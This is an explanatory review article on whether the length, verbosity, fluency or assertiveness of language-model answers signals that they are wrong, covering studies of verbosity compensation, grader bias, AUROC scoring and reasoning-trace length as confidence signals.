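# Verbosity as a signal of unreliability when language models work near the edge of their competence

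## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They produce smooth, well-organised prose on almost any question, including those they get wrong. A reader who needs the answer usually can't check it, so researchers have looked for warning signs in the text itself, of which length is the easiest to measure.

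Take a question that Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, use as an example: which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? The brief answer is "Dracula", and it is right. One model replied that Pistacia has more species. A chatbot with no instruction to be brief might stretch that reply into something like this (the wording is invented):

> Pistacia has more species. It is a genus in the cashew family, and it includes the pistachio tree, whereas Dracula, a group of orchids, is the smaller genus.

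The claim is that when a model works near the edge of its competence, its longer, smoother or more assertive answers are more often wrong. Length, smoothness and assertiveness are different properties, so evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

### Terms

The edge of competence means the questions, domains or languages in which a model is sometimes right and often wrong. If a model is always right or always wrong, length can't help predict which answers are wrong. The edge also moves as models improve. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a best full-set score of 8.0% on its 2,500 expert-written questions, which were chosen because the models of the day failed them. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the company's table in *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 74.2%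 for that model, with tools. Any finding about where length signals error is therefore specific to particular models at a particular date.

Length is the number of words or tokens in an answer. The invented answer has 28 words. Verbosity is the part of that length that an editor could cut without losing information. The closing remark that Dracula is the smaller genus is verbosity because it repeats the opening sentence. Nobody asked for the remark about the pistachio tree, but it isn't verbosity because cutting it would lose a fact. Zhang and colleagues similarly call a response verbose if fewer tokens could carry the same meaning. A 500-word answer with no padding is therefore less verbose than a ten-word answer that is half padding.

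A hallucination is content that is false or that the given source does not support, and the statement about Pistacia is one. If the model had no information on the size of either genus and made up something plausible, the statement is also a confabulation. The answer makes four claims, counting the repeated one once, and one is false, so the error rate per claim is 25%. Someone who only wanted to know which genus is larger would call the whole answer wrong.

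Fluency is how smooth, grammatical and well organised a text is, regardless of whether it is true. Assertiveness is how certain the wording sounds, from hedged to unqualified. The invented answer is both fluent and assertive.

Assertiveness bears on calibration, the match between a model's stated or perceived confidence and its actual accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right half the time on the questions where it states 50% confidence. A more accurate model can be less well calibrated. Among the fifteen models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated. A well-calibrated model can also still hallucinate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it attaches 0% confidence to every answer, while a model that is always right has the largest possible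 error if it does the same.

### Four reasons why long answers might be wrong more often

Uncertainty may cause a model to pad its answers. Zhang and colleagues, who call this behaviour verbosity compensation, looked at the probabilities a model assigned to candidates for the first token of its answer. When the model was confident, an informative token had a clearly higher probability than the others. When it was uncertain, the probabilities were flatter and the model produced a safer token, such as the start of a restatement of the question. A token like that can't end a sentence, so the answer had to continue. The evidence for this mechanism is a qualitative look at example distributions, which makes it plausible but not established.

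Another possibility is that hard questions cause both the length and the errors. A hard problem takes more steps to work through and also goes wrong more often, so the two could occur together without any other connection. Among the ten best performers on the chemistry benchmark *MolecularIQ* (2026), responses were much longer on questions that a model failed on every try than on questions it solved on every try. Many of the models tested are reasoning models, which write out their working (the reasoning trace) before a final answer, and *MolecularIQ* suggests that models write longer traces when they are struggling. That may be so, but the comparison is between hard and easy questions, and the result would look the same if the extra length did no harm.

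An answer with more claims also has more chances to contain a false one, even when the model is not uncertain and the questions are equally difficult.

Training may also reward length regardless of what the model knows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that score well on a reward model, which is itself trained on human preferences. If the reward model has a length bias, meaning that it favours longer answers by more than their quality justifies, the trained model will write at length about everything. Zhang and colleagues cite Singhal and others (2023), who found that optimising for length was a significant factor in RLHF.

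These explanations predict different things once an experimenter holds difficulty or the number of claims fixed:

| Explanation | Difficulty held fixed | Number of claims held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty makes the model pad | Wordier answers are still wrong more often | Wordier answers are still wrong more often, since padding adds words and not claims |
| Hard questions cause both | The link disappears | The link remains, as long as the questions differ in difficulty |
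| More claims, more chances to err | Longer answers still contain an error more often | The link disappears |
| Training rewards length | No link | No link |

Rewarded length, in the bottom row, explains why there are so many long answers, but on this account training should make length a worse warning sign. If a model writes 300 words on every question, easy or hard, readers can't use length to tell which answers are wrong. Training can still lead to more errors, because the extra claims in longer answers give the model more to get wrong.

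Holding difficulty fixed is also harder than it looks in the table. If an experimenter measures a question's difficulty by how often the model fails it, controlling for difficulty also controls for most of the model's uncertainty. The padding explanation will then seem to fail, but only because the control has removed the effect it predicts. Sampling many answers to the same question and comparing the long ones with the short ones avoids some of this problem. Another design is to tell the model how long its answer should be. Its uncertainty then no longer determines the length, so any remaining link between length and reliability comes from the length itself or from what the model fills it with.

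### The chance of at least one error

If each claim in an answer has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, then an answer with *n* claims has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of containing at least one error. That chance is 23% for 5 claims and 64% for 20. A grader who fails any answer containing an error will therefore fail the longer answer nearly three times as often, even though the model is equally reliable per claim in both.

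Neither assumption holds for real answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same people at requested lengths from 100 to 500 words. The share of true claims fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. Harder topics can't explain the drop, because the people were the same, and neither can the number of claims, because the drop is in the rate per claim. If a 5-claim answer had the error rate of the shortest biographies (5.5%) and a 20-claim answer had that of the longest (9.5%), their chances of containing at least one error would be 25% and 86%. The effect was smaller for topics other than people, where 98.1% of claims were true at 100 words and 96.9% at 500.

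The evidence on whether errors are independent is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that a false claim made the next claim only slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1) and had no detectable effect on later claims. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), however, the share of correct claims so far was the strongest predictor of whether the next one would be correct. These results may be compatible. Zhao and colleagues' correlation measures departures from each biography's average error rate, so it excludes the difference between people the model knows well and people it hardly knows, whereas the share of correct claims so far still reflects differences of that kind.

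If errors cluster by topic, the simple formula overstates the risk. For example, a model could make no errors on half of its topics and have a 10% error rate per claim on the other half. Its average would still be 5%, but the chance that a 20-claim answer contains an error would be 44%, not the 64% the formula gives.

### Scoring a warning sign

The usual score for a warning sign is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the signal rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. A score below 0.5 means that the signal tends to rate right answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

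Suppose a model gives three right answers, of 12, 20 and 35 words, and two wrong ones, of 30 and 50 words. The 50-word answer is longer than all three right ones, and the 30-word answer is longer than two of them. The wrong answer is therefore longer in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so if a model is nearly always right, most of its long answers could be right even at 0.83.

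Hedging, the opposite of assertiveness, does much worse than that. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.56. It is this low because of ties, which count as half. If the signal is simply whether an answer contains a hedge, those two rates imply that in about 70% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, both contain a hedge or neither does. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so assertive wording was, if anything, a faint sign of being right. For assertiveness, then, the claim as it is usually put looks too strong, since a confident tone fails to warn of error but does not signal it.

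### When the grader depends on length

Computing an AUROC requires labeling each answer as correct or incorrect. With thousands of answers, a program usually does the labeling, and if its mistakes depend on answer length, length will seem to predict error.

ROUGE-L is a common choice. It finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. The F1 version combines the share of the reference that appears in this sequence with the share of the answer that does. For the question about the two genera, "Dracula" scores a perfect 1, while the equally correct "Dracula has more species" scores 0.4 and "The genus Dracula has more species than Pistacia" scores 0.22. Several studies have counted an answer as correct only if it scores at least 0.5, which would mark both full sentences wrong.

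Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, measured how much the choice of grader affects the link between length and correctness. They gave four small models four sets of short factual questions, asked for a single brief sentence each time, and changed only the grader. Under the F1 versions of ROUGE and two other popular graders, longer answers were much less likely to count as correct, with rank correlations between length and correctness of −0.5 to −0.7. When another language model judged the answers, the correlation was about zero. Length was competitive with other ways of detecting errors under the word-matching graders, but it came last under the language-model judge.

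The judge's labels are more credible than ROUGE-L's. Four people each checked 450 of the answers, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 to 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). ROUGE-L F1 with the 0.5 threshold had a kappa of 0.

A grader doesn't have to be perfect, though. Santilli and colleagues prove that grading mistakes unrelated to a signal only pull its AUROC towards 0.5. By their formula, if 90% of the answers a grader passes are right and 90% of those it fails are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. A worthless signal stays at 0.5, and can look useful only if the grader's mistakes correlate with it.

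*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) makes the same criticism of ROUGE but reaches a different conclusion about length as a warning sign for short factual answers. It also found that established detectors performed worse when a better grader was used. One of them, based on how improbable an answer's words were under the model, fell from an AUROC of 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral-7B on one set of questions. But simple measures such as the mean and standard deviation of answer length still matched or beat more elaborate methods. Differences in design may explain some of the conflict. Santilli and colleagues asked for one sentence every time, which leaves length less room to vary. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for concise answers and counted refusals as hallucinations. A refusal usually takes a sentence where an answer takes a word or two, so some of the hallucinations that length detected may have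 been refusals.

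## Short questions: wordy answers are wrong more often

The question about Dracula and Pistacia comes from a direct test of whether wordy answers are wrong more often. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 language models short questions, told them to answer as briefly as possible, and compared the brief replies with the wordy ones. The models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

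The researchers used five sets of 410 to 500 questions. For Qasper, the model reads a research paper and answers a question about it. LongBench questions require combining facts from several passages, and NarrativeQA questions are about whole books and film scripts, which average 70,000 words. In NQ30, the relevant document is in the middle of 30 documents. MMLU normally consists of multiple-choice exam questions, but here the options served only as hints. The researchers kept questions whose reference answer had at most three words, and looked for sets that were hard for the models, since a model that is nearly always right should rarely pad its answers.

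The prompt asked for a single phrase, then for three words, and forbade repeating the question or explaining the answer. Any reply of more than three tokens counted as verbose. A "token" here seems to be a word or punctuation mark rather than a word piece, because "34,432 users" counted as concise but "Pig, donkey, rabbit" (three words and two commas) counted as verbose.

### Five kinds of padding

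Zhang and colleagues read through verbose replies from six combinations of model and dataset and sorted them into five types:

| Type | Question | Reference answer | Model's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity | What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large |
| Repeating the question | Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
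| Enumerating | What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Extra detail | Which NFL player has the record for the 40-yard dash? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
| Extra formatting | What types of activities occur in (a named place)? | Alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore" |

The mix of verbosity types varied a lot. Repeating the question made up 68% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's cases on MMLU, while enumeration was the model's most common type on Qasper, at 48%. The researchers sorted only replies that were at least partly wrong, so the types describe wordy wrong answers and don't show how likely a reply of a given type is to be wrong.

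Some of these replies have no words that an editor could cut without loss, so they aren't verbose in the strict sense. Cutting "donkey" or "4.24 seconds" would remove a claim. "Disappearances folklore" has only two words, and the quotation marks took it over the limit. The three-token rule therefore counts padding, extra claims and punctuation alike.

### How large the gap is

The score was recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply. Extra words can lower ROUGE-L F1 but not recall, which if anything favours wordy replies. Recall is still crude. The reply "Pig, donkey, rabbit" scores zero against the reference answer "Bunny costumes", although a rabbit costume is arguably right.

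Averaged over the models, concise replies had higher recall on every dataset:

| Dataset | Concise replies (%) | Verbose replies (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qasper | 62.76 | 42.42 | 20.34 |
| MMLU | 65.75 | 53.06 | 12.69 |
| NarrativeQA | 39.03 | 29.66 | 9.37 |
| NQ30 | 54.57 | 45.25 | 9.32 |
| LongBench | 50.52 | 41.87 | 8.65 |

The mean gap between concise and verbose replies was 12.07 points, and the largest was 27.61 points, for Llama-3-70B on Qasper. Concise replies did better in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. In the other seven, the largest lead for verbose replies was 9.43 points, for Gemini 1.5 Flash on NarrativeQA.

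Four of the reversals were on NarrativeQA, all for models that could take in at least 32,000 tokens. The researchers cut each text to fit the model, so a model limited to 8,000 tokens saw less than a tenth of an average book and must often have answered without the relevant passage. This may be why, on NarrativeQA, the gap relative to a model's average recall tended to be smaller for models that could take in more text (a correlation of −0.61), while the correlation was about zero on MMLU and NQ30. But the cuts can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku could take in an average book and still showed gaps of about 19 points. General ability, measured by users' votes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, was at most weakly related to the gap.

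A large recall gap doesn't necessarily make verbosity a good warning sign. Llama-3-70B was verbose on only 14% of the Qasper questions, so most of its errors came in concise replies. If we treat recall as the chance that a reply is right, about 21% of its wrong replies and 8% of its right ones were verbose, which gives an AUROC of 0.57. GPT-4o had a slightly smaller gap on Qasper (26.31 points) but was verbose more often, so its AUROC is higher, at 0.62. For the average gap of 12 points, the AUROC is about 0.55, no better than hedging. The exact length of a reply might predict errors better than a yes-or-no label, but the recall gap can't show whether it does.

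Two of the verbosity rates in the paper are misleading. The abstract gives 50.40% for GPT-4, but this is GPT-4o's rate on NarrativeQA alone, and its mean over the five datasets is 29.39%. The paper gives Mistral-7B an average of 74.19%, which is higher than its rate on any of the five datasets. The mean of those rates is 53.63%. A typing error seems likely, because the NarrativeQA rate is 41.40% in one table and 14.20% in another, and entering it as 144.20% would produce exactly the printed average. With the average corrected, about a third of all replies were verbose, despite the repeated instruction to be brief.

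*Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2025), a workshop version of the same study, replaced the three-token rule with GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge. The judge's labels matched human labels for 93 of 100 replies. The mean gap fell to 8.57 points and the Qasper gap to 13.48, although Llama-3-70B's gap on Qasper was still 24.12. This version also sampled 600 questions per dataset and dropped the request for three words, so the switch to a judge may not account for the whole change.

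The judge is given the reference answer and checks each reply for anything redundant compared with it. A reply that matches the reference exactly can't be verbose by that standard, which could create part of the gap. Gemini 1.5 Flash's reversal on NarrativeQA disappeared, but its recall there dropped from about 40% to 2%, so that run probably failed. Gemini 1.0 Pro, with recall in its usual range, now had a reversal of 9.96 points.

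### Does an uncertain first word cause the padding?

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that an uncertain model starts with a safe word and then has to keep going. One Qasper question asks for the average sentence length in a dataset, and the correct answer is 15.5. Llama-3-8B gave "Average" a 48% chance of being its first token, a quotation mark 29% and "15" only 18%. It answered, wrongly, "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". When asked how many people were used to measure user satisfaction, it gave "34" a 98% chance of coming first and correctly answered "34,432 users". The paper prints six such examples, all from one model on one dataset.

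In all four models the researchers checked, longer replies came with more uncertainty, and uncertainty rose sharply at around three tokens. For three of the models, they measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probabilities to its own words. The extra words rarely contained the answer. Cutting Llama-3-8B's verbose Qasper replies to their first four tokens lowered recall only from 44.93% to 43.13%.

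None of this shows that the first token is what makes replies long. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured how flat the first-token distribution is and compared it with both correctness and length. They skipped punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", took the 100 likeliest tokens at the first position with any content, rescaled their probabilities *p*ᵢ to sum to 1, and defined confidence as

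1 − *H* / log 100, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

*H* is the entropy of the distribution. Confidence is 0 when all 100 tokens are equally likely, which is when entropy is highest, and 1 when a single token has all the probability. If the five probabilities that Zhang and colleagues print for each example are the whole distribution, the reply beginning with "Average" has a confidence of 0.74 and the one beginning with "34" has a confidence of 0.97.

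Gabriel and Wang tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia-style datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. First-token confidence predicted correctness well (mean AUROC 0.82), so a flat first-token distribution does go with error. But confidence correlated only weakly with answer length (−0.11 to −0.25). If uncertainty itself lengthened answers, unsure wrong answers should be longer than confident wrong ones. There was little sign of this on PopQA, where the correlation shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 once they controlled for correctness. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the three models.

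This counts against the mechanism but doesn't refute it. Gabriel and Wang skipped punctuation and prefixes, which left out some of the safe openings that Zhang and colleagues had in mind, and their models may have had less freedom to pad.

Models also pad answers for reasons other than lack of knowledge. The benchmark in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) includes messages with so little information that the best response is a brief acknowledgment or a request for clarification. Many models wrote at length anyway, which the paper attributes to a habit of offering generic help. Newer models were not briefer. Among 57 models, the correlation between release date and excess length was 0.21, a slight upward trend that could be chance. To the extent that padding is a habit, it is weak evidence that a particular answer is wrong.

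### Difficulty and the cascade

The main weakness of the recall gap is that the concise and verbose replies answer different questions, so hard questions could cause both the padding and the errors.

Zhang and colleagues try to deal with this in an appendix by pooling the replies of all 14 models on each dataset. Verbose replies still had lower recall, by 6 to 16 points, but pooling doesn't hold question difficulty fixed. If twelve models give verbose, wrong replies to a hard question, that question adds twelve wrong replies to the verbose group, while an easy question adds most of its right replies to the concise group.

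The paper's proposed remedy, a cascade, provides some indirect evidence about difficulty. A weak model answers first, and if its reply is verbose, a stronger model answers instead. On Qasper, Mistral-7B was verbose 63.81% of the time and GPT-4o 31.79%, but the cascade of the two was verbose only 16.60% of the time, because its final reply is verbose only if both models' replies are. (The abstract gives 16.16% for Qasper, but that figure is the mean over all five datasets.)

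If the same hard questions made every model pad, the stronger model would pad much more often on the questions that reach it than on questions in general. The published frequencies allow a rough check:

| Cascade | Stronger model verbose, all questions | Stronger model verbose, questions passed on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B to GPT-4o | 29% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 33% |
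| Gemma-2-9B to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18% | 32% |

The right-hand column divides the cascade's mean verbosity rate by the weaker model's. The models' padding overlaps somewhat, especially in the last pair, but less than expected if difficulty common to all models were the main cause. Padding therefore seems to depend a good deal on the model. This is equally consistent with gaps in a model's knowledge and with a formatting habit, such as using quotation marks.

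Zhang and colleagues also used verbosity to decide which questions to send to a more expensive model. At the same cost, sending the questions that had drawn verbose replies gave better scores than sending random questions or those whose replies had the highest perplexity. This is not good evidence for length as a warning sign, because the score was F1, which, unlike recall, goes down when a reply contains extra words. Replacing a long reply with a short one can therefore raise the score even when the two are equally correct.

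### From repetition to invention

Padding with redundant words is one way a model can fill space when it has run out of knowledge. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, studied other ways by asking models for more facts than exist. One prompt begins a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings. The rings have only five, so a model that continues past those must repeat itself or make something up. They used 95 questions of this kind, none with more than 15 correct answers, and classified each item as correct, repeated or hallucinated.

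The Pythia models allowed the cleanest comparison because they come in eight sizes and share the same training data. The small models mostly repeated themselves. The larger ones repeated less and gave more correct answers, but also more false ones. Longer training had the same effect, and instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, usually did too. The pattern persisted when the prompt no longer specified 25 items. From smaller to larger Pythia models, repeated answers fell from 16.4 to 9.7 and false answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

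Ivgi and colleagues then asked about people who don't exist, such as an invented manga artist called Haru Tanemura, so that no answer could be correct. None of the models abstained. Hallucinations made up about 15% of the items from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters, and over 30% of those from larger ones.

A list that names the same colour six times is obviously padded, but a list of plausible, false titles contains nothing redundant, so by the strict definition it isn't verbose. If stronger models invent items where weaker ones repeat themselves, looking for redundant words will catch fewer of the stronger models' failures.

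Within a single output, models also usually gave correct items first, then false ones, then repetitions. The task partly explains why correct items came first, since only false or repeated ones are left once the correct answers run out, but it doesn't explain why repetitions came after false items. Biographies of little-known people, written as ordinary prose, also became more repetitive as they went on.

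Attempts to suppress one behaviour tended to produce another. Adding randomness to word choice reduced repetition but increased hallucination. Ivgi and colleagues also told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more, but nearly all the models hallucinated more. Llama 3 70B was a partial exception. It often stopped early or changed the subject, but the items it did give were false about as often as before.

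These results come from old and mostly small models (Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3). Ivgi and colleagues note that further training on human preferences might teach models not to hallucinate, and that commercial products often add checks around the model. Without new tests, we can't assume that the trend from repetition to invention holds for current systems.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

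Later studies have mixed results, and none of those below repeats the three-word test on current models. For short factual questions, *The Illusion of Progress* found length useful as a warning sign, while Santilli and colleagues did not. Gabriel and Wang report that wrong answers tended to be longer, but they tested three models from the same generation as Zhang and colleagues'.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that when the user supplied a task over several turns, longer replies were associated with worse performance on five of six tasks. The paper suggests that longer replies contain more assumptions, which then confuse the model in later turns. That explanation doesn't apply to a single short question, because there are no later turns.

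*HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays, including the more recent Gemini 3 Flash. Across all question types, response length predicted whether a response contained a hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782. For narrowly targeted questions, the closest equivalent to the short questions here, the AUROC was 0.449, slightly worse than guessing. Responses to those questions were all short, so their length varied little. The overall figure may be higher partly because longer responses contain more statements.

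*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models. Correct responses had a median length of 280 tokens and incorrect ones 256. When the models also received a report of relevant evidence, the medians were 660 for correct responses and 668 for incorrect ones. Using greater length to predict error would give an AUROC of 0.48 without the report and 0.50 with it.

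That is strong evidence against a universal rule that longer answers are worse, but it doesn't directly contradict Zhang and colleagues. The comparison pools models whose accuracy without the evidence report ranged from 37% to 88%, and if the better models also wrote more, pooling would hide a link between length and error within each model. The tasks also differ, since a 280-token explanation is ordinary for a radiology question, whereas Zhang and colleagues told their models to use three words, so a longer reply broke that instruction.

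## Reasoning models: long reasoning before wrong answers

Reasoning models typically write much more than a 280-token explanation before they answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 5,251 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 16,058 on the harder AIME competition.

Readers may see little of this reasoning, because many commercial chatbots show only a summary of the trace or hide it. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a way of detecting errors from the trace, notes that companies' reasoning models don't give developers the probabilities of the reasoning tokens either. A long trace full of false starts can still end in a brief, assertive answer, so trace length and answer length are separate signals.

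### Why a trace grows

A reasoning trace continues until the model produces a marker that ends it. Before then, the model can try another approach (branching), return to an earlier step (backtracking) or retest its candidate answer (rechecking). Each of these lengthens the trace, and a model does them more often when its attempts keep giving different results.

A toy model shows how repeated checking could link length to error. Suppose a trace ends at the first check that confirms the current answer, and each check takes 200 tokens. If a check confirms the answer 90% of the time on easier questions and 40% of the time on harder ones, the average trace takes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 checks (about 222 tokens) on the easier questions and 1/0.4 = 2.5 checks (500 tokens) on the harder ones. Traces are longer where the model's attempts disagree, which is also where its answer is more likely to be wrong. But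 40% of traces on the harder questions still end after one check, so they are as short as most traces on the easier questions.

### Trace length as a confidence signal

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, compared six reasoning models with two baselines, the ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, mostly on medicine, science and general knowledge. A language model judged the answers, which largely avoids the length bias of graders like ROUGE-L.

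Averaged over the datasets and three prompts, trace length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.75 for the reasoning models and 0.57 to 0.60 for the ordinary ones. Althoubi quotes the 0.75 as 0.79, but the averages in Devic and colleagues' tables get that high only when length is combined with the model's stated confidence. For the reasoning models, stated confidence alone did about as well as length, and combining the two usually did better than either.

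Scores differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, length reached 0.85 for one model. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.64. The larger reasoning models got 76–80% of the TriviaQA questions right but only 39–46% of the SuperGPQA ones. In general, the signal was weaker on datasets where accuracy was lower, which makes length less useful as a warning near the edge of a model's competence. NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, was an exception. The larger models were right only about half the time, but length still scored 0.66 to 0.75.

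The 4,096-token cap on responses in the main tables doesn't seem to explain much of the link between long traces and wrong answers, even though a trace that hits the cap may end without an answer and so count as wrong. With double the limit, and some randomness in word choice, the average fell from 0.735 to 0.728 for the model OpenThinker2 and from 0.720 to 0.693 for Skywork-OR1.

A bigger limitation is that the six reasoning models are closely related. All are versions of Qwen2.5, and all learned, directly or through another model, from traces generated by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They may share behaviors that other reasoning models lack.

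### A length bias from training

The link between length and error could be an artifact of training. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, samples several responses to a problem and calculates each one's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. It then divides the advantage by the response's length. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.002 in a 500-token response but only −0.0005 in a 2,000-token one. GRPO therefore penalises long wrong responses less per token and rewards short correct ones more.

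Devic and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5 model for about 200 steps with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by response length. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the signal can strengthen without the bias that this division introduces.

But both gains are only about three points, much less than the gap between the larger ordinary model and its best reasoning versions. The experiment doesn't rule out that a length bias contributed to that gap. Skywork-OR1's developers also removed the division, but Devic and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have inherited a bias from earlier training, including that of DeepSeek-R1.

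### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues think that length works as a signal of unreliability because long traces contain many "forking tokens". A token is forking if the model's distribution over next tokens has high entropy, on average, at the places where that token appears, meaning the text could easily have gone another way. Forking tokens include "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "Another".

For each dataset, the researchers took the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy and counted how often they occurred in each trace. In two reasoning models, the median correlation between this count and trace length was well above 0.8. The count was also about as good as length at predicting wrong answers. For OpenThinker2, its average AUROC was 0.738, against 0.728 for length. In the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, both were weak predictors (0.586 and 0.595). Counting a single word, most often "maybe",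 gave 0.724 for OpenThinker2, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best word for each dataset after seeing the results.

All this is consistent with the idea that traces grow by branching, but doesn't establish it, because a longer text will contain more of almost any common word.

### Reasoning switched on and off

Althoubi tested whether length is informative because of reasoning training. Qwen3 models can answer with reasoning on or off, so the same weights can serve as both the reasoning model and its control. The study used two Qwen3 models in both modes, two Olmo-3-Think reasoning models and two Gemma 3 models, which Althoubi describes as having no reasoning training. Counting each Qwen3 mode as a separate model, eight models each answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, giving 74,944 samples.

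The grader accepted only an exact match with the correct number or option letter, so it did not penalize length itself. The only bias against long answers came from counting unreadable answers as wrong, since these tended to be longer in the Gemma models. This bias affects only the multiple-choice results.

Length was a much better signal than in the earlier study, but only on some benchmarks. Its AUROC was 0.757 to 0.965 on the three sets of open-ended mathematics problems (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice sets (GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro). In the table below, the last column subtracts the loss that Althoubi reports from the MATH-500 figure:

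| Model | Reasoning | MATH-500 | Other four benchmarks, pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | No | 0.929 | 0.709 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | Yes | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | Yes | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.854 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.838 | 0.727 |

On MATH-500, the AUROC for length averaged 0.878 in models without reasoning and 0.872 in models with it. Length can therefore be a strong signal without reasoning training. However, the models without reasoning averaged higher because of the Gemma models. When reasoning was switched on in the same Qwen3 weights, the AUROC rose slightly, by 0.030 for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger.

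Length's AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks. The drop probably has more to do with the kind of question than with unfamiliar data, since 498 of the 671 problems in those four sets are multiple choice. Althoubi presents it as a failure to carry over to unfamiliar data and calls length the least portable signal in the study. But the other benchmarks were unfamiliar only in that Althoubi had fitted some of the other signals on MATH-500, and counting tokens requires no fitting. The highest AUROC, 0.965, also came from AMC, one of the "unfamiliar" sets.

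### Does answer format reconcile the two studies?

Althoubi argues that both sets of results are right and that answer format explains the difference. In open-ended mathematics, a hard problem takes many more steps than an easy one, so length varies a lot and increases with difficulty. Most of Devic and colleagues' questions were multiple choice or short factual questions, and Althoubi argues that length hardly varies on these.

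Multiple choice also weakens any warning sign because some of the right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing right. Its accuracy is *a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*. Nothing in its output can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so by Althoubi's derivation the best possible AUROC is

*K*/*a* + ½(1 − *K*)*c*/*a*.

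With four answer options and *K* = 0.5, accuracy is 62.5% and no signal can score above 0.90. For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, the ceiling was 0.735. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the ceiling was at least 0.98 for every model, so guessing can't explain weak results there.

Format can't be the whole explanation either, because Devic and colleagues gave the ordinary and the reasoning models the same questions in the same formats, and length was still a better signal of error for the reasoning models. Length also wasn't consistently a better signal on their free-response questions than on their multiple-choice ones. For OpenThinker2, its score averaged 0.84 and 0.73 on the two free-response sets, and 0.82 and 0.80 on two of the multiple-choice sets (MMLU and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions). In Althoubi's study, all the open-ended problems are mathematics and most of the multiple-choice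 ones are not, so the subject could matter as much as the format.

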